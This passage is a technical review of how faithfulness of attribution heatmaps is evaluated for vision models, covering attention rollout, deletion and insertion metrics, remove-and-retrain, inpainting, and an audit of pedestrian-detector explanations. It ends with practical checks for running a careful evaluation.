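*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. No complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can rely on different features. The insurer's model that could charge for either speeding or night driving is a simple example.

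### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights in transformers may not avoid these problems, even though they seem to. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that raw attention isn't necessarily the same as importance.

Attention rollout tries to follow the flow of information through all layers. It averages the attention matrices of each layer, A, and combines them step by step:

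R = ½(A + I) × R from the previous layer

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the information that skips the attention step. The formula contains no class score. In an image classifier, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" therefore get the same map, and randomising the final classification layer leaves it unchanged. EIVE partly avoids this by following the one object query that produced the detection.

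*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. Attention rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly, and it could be applied to only one of the seven transformers. Its maps don't depend on the class being explained, which makes their stability less impressive. Rankings of methods on convolutional networks didn't carry over reliably to transformers, so an engineer who switches to a transformer should repeat the comparison.

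*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness by removing image patches from a transformer's input, once from most to least important and once from least to most important, and taking the difference between the two areas under the curve. A larger difference means greater faithfulness. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method 0.38. Rollout trailed by much more on photographs from COCO, where it scored 0.18, LRP 0.40 and the new method 0.44.

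Rollout did well in one industrial test. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) classified defects on semiconductor wafers and got a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.21 for a transformer with rollout, against 0.43 to 0.53 for three other networks with Grad-CAM. But RISE scored about 0.1 on all the networks, and the order of the networks reversed when pixels were blurred instead of set to zero. Jia and colleagues sensibly treat faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the explanation method and the way pixels are removed.

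Attention is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. The models did need the patches they attended to most, since hiding the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from 11 features of the attention maps, and the classifiers were right only 52% to 55% of the time. A deeper classifier fitted to one architecture reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps do contain some information about correctness.

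Attention can be much more faithful in some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a visual grounder, which picks out relevant parts of the image. Hiding the regions the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This difference is good evidence that the grounder's attention marks what the model needs. Its attention may be more faithful because the grounder is designed to find those regions, whereas attention in an ordinary transformer serves many purposes.

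*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the middle position that attention maps are worth keeping but need statistical filtering. It also compares the filtered maps with where people look, but this tests whether the maps are plausible, not whether they reflect the model. A driving model's attention map could highlight the same pedestrian a human driver looks at, and the model could still plan the wrong path.

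## Why scores of faithfulness can mislead

Most comparisons between attribution methods rest on deletion and insertion scores. Both measure a network's output on images with parts missing, a kind of image the network never saw in training. If blacking out a pedestrian's legs makes a detector miss the pedestrian, the detector may have relied on the legs, or it may have failed because the black patch made the image too unlike its training data.

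*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a classifier can fail on altered images mainly because they are unfamiliar. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

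Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out patches of an image pushes a convolutional classifier towards answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which the altered image does resemble. A pedestrian detector has no class for crosswords, so it would probably miss the pedestrian instead, and the heatmap would score better on a deletion test as a result. They also found that, for the convolutional network, removing the patches LIME scored highest changed the prediction about as often as removing patches chosen by LIME's explanation of a different network or by a random explanation.

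### What the cures leave unsolved

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Their experiments needed 2,700 trainings, five for each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also tests the new networks instead of the one the engineer wants to explain. A new network can learn to use other pixels that carry the same information as the removed ones, so accuracy may hardly fall even if the original network relied on the removed pixels.

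The new network can also learn to infer the answer from the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that identifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the program cuts a hole there, and the new network can learn to use the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score. The paper's alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make it harder to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

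Blurring a heatmap can improve its score on both tests, even though blurring can't add information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring heatmaps before the tests improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The reason seems to be that blurred heatmaps cause the tests to remove solid blocks of pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. A coarse heatmap may therefore score better than a detailed one without being more faithful.

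Blurring the image makes it look less unnatural than blacking it out, but *IBO* (2024) points out that blur obscures information without eliminating it. For example, a pedestrian's outline is still visible after blurring.

Inpainting looks more convincing but fails in a different way. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, the program removes it, and the generative model paints new snow. The classifier's confidence doesn't fall, so the faithful heatmap looks wrong. The same problem could occur with a detector that relies on zebra crossings, because the generative model would probably fill a gap in a crossing with matching stripes.

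The generative models have practical limits too. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) inpaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the model often adds another object. It also scores patches, because the model struggles to fill in scattered single pixels. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which uses inpainting inside LIME, lets the user widen each gap by a margin. This should help when a leftover strip of coat would prompt the model to paint the person back in, but it also removes pixels that belong to other regions.

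Vision transformers allow a cleaner solution because they can drop the tokens for removed patches instead of replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and LIME's explanations did clearly better than random ones. This doesn't work for convolutional detectors, or for DETR-type detectors with a convolutional backbone, because convolutions need a complete grid of pixels.

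### The replacement can pick the winner

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on one classifier and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test depended on what replaced the removed pixels. They prove that this happens even with a linear model. For example, if f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, setting b to zero lowers the output by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3. Gradient times input, which ranks b first, therefore scores higher than the plain gradient, which ranks a first. If the test adds random noise to a feature instead, the size of the change depends only on the weights, 3 and 1, so the plain gradient scores higher.

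They found that none of the usual replacements both removes information and still gives the network a fairly normal image. They propose an artificial image, optimised until the network's last hidden layer outputs only zeros. This is a better compromise, but every network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

Rankings by insertion changed much less with the replacement, but about 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from an empty image and may mainly reward heatmaps that get the network out of that state quickly. This is a reason to be careful with methods that lead on insertion but not on deletion, as EIVE did on street scenes.

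### Weak detections get good scores

The deletion score has another flaw, which would remain even with a perfect replacement. The area under the confidence curve depends on where the curve starts. Take the earlier pedestrian with confidence 0.90 and a second one, half hidden by a van, with a confidence of 0.30 and a curve a third as high at every step. Their deletion scores are:

| Order of removal | Confidence 0.90 | Confidence 0.30 |
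|---|---|---|
| Most important patch first | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Least important patch first | 0.61 | 0.20 |

If removing pixels never raises the confidence, no map of the weak detection can score above 0.30. Even the worst possible map of the weak detection therefore scores lower than the best possible map of the strong one, although a lower score is supposed to mean a more faithful map.

Dividing each curve by its starting value fixes the problem in this example, since both pedestrians then score 0.29 and 0.67. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) does this when it compares networks that differ in confidence. The division works badly for very weak detections. With a starting value of 0.05, a random wobble of 0.02 becomes 0.4.

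*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports the same problem with deepfake detectors, where deletion curves ranked them in the opposite order to every other measure. It instead uses the rank correlation between each patch's score and the effect of removing that patch alone, which doesn't depend on the starting value. But removing one patch at a time has the same weakness as occlusion, because removing one of the pedestrian's legs can have little effect while the other is still visible.

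### An audit of pedestrian detections

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, October 2026) measured how much this matters for driving. The detector, YOLOv8s, was a small one-stage model trained on COCO and left unchanged. The images came from PIE and JAAD, two datasets of pedestrians recorded from moving vehicles. Florez-Zela used 300 correct detections from each dataset, 100 from each third of the confidence range, and fixed the thirds before computing any heatmap.

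It explained every detection with D-RISE, using 2,000 masks and five random seeds, and with EigenCAM, which shows the main pattern in a layer's activations and ignores the class. The deletion test ran on a crop around the pedestrian and tracked confidence multiplied by overlap with the original box. The value of this product before any deletion is the detection strength. (The text says that deletion stopped at half of the crop, but the list of settings says 30%.)

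| Confidence | D-RISE deletion score, PIE | D-RISE deletion score, JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle third | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Highest third | 0.200 | 0.161 |

The detector's weakest detections appear to have the most faithful explanations, mostly because their starting values are lower and not because of a real difference that would be good for safety. For D-RISE, the rank correlation between deletion score and detection strength was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. EigenCAM's scores had a similar correlation of 0.74, so the problem is in the test, not D-RISE.

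Grouping detections by the detector's reported confidence doesn't solve this problem. Within the lowest-confidence third, confidence on the full frame had almost no correlation with the deletion score, while strength on the crop still had a correlation of 0.73 on PIE and 0.80 on JAAD. Florez-Zela therefore sorted the detections into five bins by strength and compared the two datasets within each bin. A positive gap means the deletion score was higher on PIE, so the explanations were less faithful there.

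| Detection strength | Detections, PIE and JAAD | Gap, D-RISE | Gap, EigenCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 and 76 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 and 40 | 0.034 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 and 61 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 and 81 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 32 and 42 | 0.011 | −0.008 |

Only the D-RISE gaps in the three middle bins are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Leftover differences in detection strength can't explain these gaps, because the average strengths on the two datasets differed by at most 0.013 in those bins. In the 0.2 to 0.4 bin, the PIE detections were also slightly weaker, which should have lowered their scores.

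EigenCAM's results are less reassuring than "no significant gap" suggests. Its gap in the 0.6 to 0.8 bin is larger than D-RISE's, but the scores vary so much that the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.120. The data can't rule out that the two methods have gaps of the same size.

According to the audit, the faithfulness of D-RISE differs between the two datasets. That may be true, but the scores could also differ if the detector can still detect PIE pedestrians after more pixels are deleted, for instance because they are less occluded. Even a faithful heatmap would then score worse on PIE. Deleting pixels in random order on both datasets would distinguish these explanations. If random deletion produced the same gap, the heatmaps would not be the cause.

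D-RISE also had a much better average score than EigenCAM overall, 0.112 against 0.350 (lower is better). Some of that lead was expected because D-RISE and the test both black out parts of the crop.

### Why the scores disagree

Even without these flaws, two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency (whether the marked part is enough for the prediction) and comprehensiveness (whether removing that part weakens the prediction).

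Suppose one map marks a pedestrian's left leg and another marks the head. The model's confidence is 0.90 on the full image, 0.50 with only the leg visible and 0.30 with only the head visible, so the leg map scores better on sufficiency. Hiding the leg lowers confidence only to 0.80, because the other leg is still visible, but hiding the head lowers it to 0.55, so the head map scores better on comprehensiveness. Both maps capture part of what the model relies on, but the two scores rank them differently. Insertion is similar to sufficiency, and deletion is similar to comprehensiveness, so deletion is the more relevant test for an investigator who asks whether the car would have missed the pedestrian without some cue.

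Some disagreements between scores come from how the test removes pixels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, removed pixels from small photographs. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when they removed the most relevant pixels first, but the ranking reversed when they started with the least relevant. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was then among the best methods. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

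They also checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. The best result was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The method with the best average score may easily score worse than others on the one frame an accident investigator cares about.

### What the pointing game rewards

The pointing game doesn't remove any of the input, so it avoids the unnatural images. But it penalises faithful maps when a model uses an object's surroundings, and it can give high scores to maps that explain nothing. A program that marked the centre of every correctly predicted box would score close to 100%. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about an edge detector. So FFAM's 99% on LiDAR objects shows that its maps look sensible, but its deletion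 score is better evidence that they are faithful.

In driving scenes, how sensible a heatmap looks is a poor guide to how faithful it is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tracked people's eyes while they searched road images for vehicles, then compared their gaze with heatmaps for two detectors. Heatmaps that resembled the gaze more closely had only slightly better insertion scores, with correlations of 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. Similarity to gaze did not correlate significantly with deletion scores.

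The gaze maps scored higher than most of the heatmaps on insertion, although the people whose gaze was recorded knew nothing about the detectors. The researchers suggest that people and detectors use similar evidence. That may be right, but gaze maps are also smooth blobs, and insertion may favour blobs, as ROAR does.

### Checks for a careful evaluation

An evaluation needs a random baseline, and random single pixels are too easy to beat. Random blocks about as coarse as the heatmap are a fairer opponent, and an edge detector is a useful addition. If a method can't beat these, its score mostly reflects the shape of the holes. (Randomising the network's weights is still a separate check.)

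Evaluations should repeat every random step, including the masks, the random baseline and any inpainting, with several seeds, because the object rankings for the Alpamayo planner were so unstable. They should report the spread across images as well as the average.

Comparisons between groups, such as day and night or two cities, should match detections by their strength in the images the test uses. The audit's five bins are a reasonable template, though 30 detections per bin are enough to find only a large gap.

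Finally, the test should use at least two ways of removing pixels, with different flaws, such as black patches and inpainting. The result is probably sound if the same explanation method scores best with each, but if the best method changes, the test can't rank the methods.

These checks take much less compute than the heatmaps. The audit's D-RISE maps took 600 × 5 × 2,000 = 6 million runs of the detector, while one set of deletion curves with 25 steps takes about 75,000. Adding a random baseline and repeating both with a second removal method would take another 225,000 runs, less than 4% of the number used for the maps, plus the time for inpainting.
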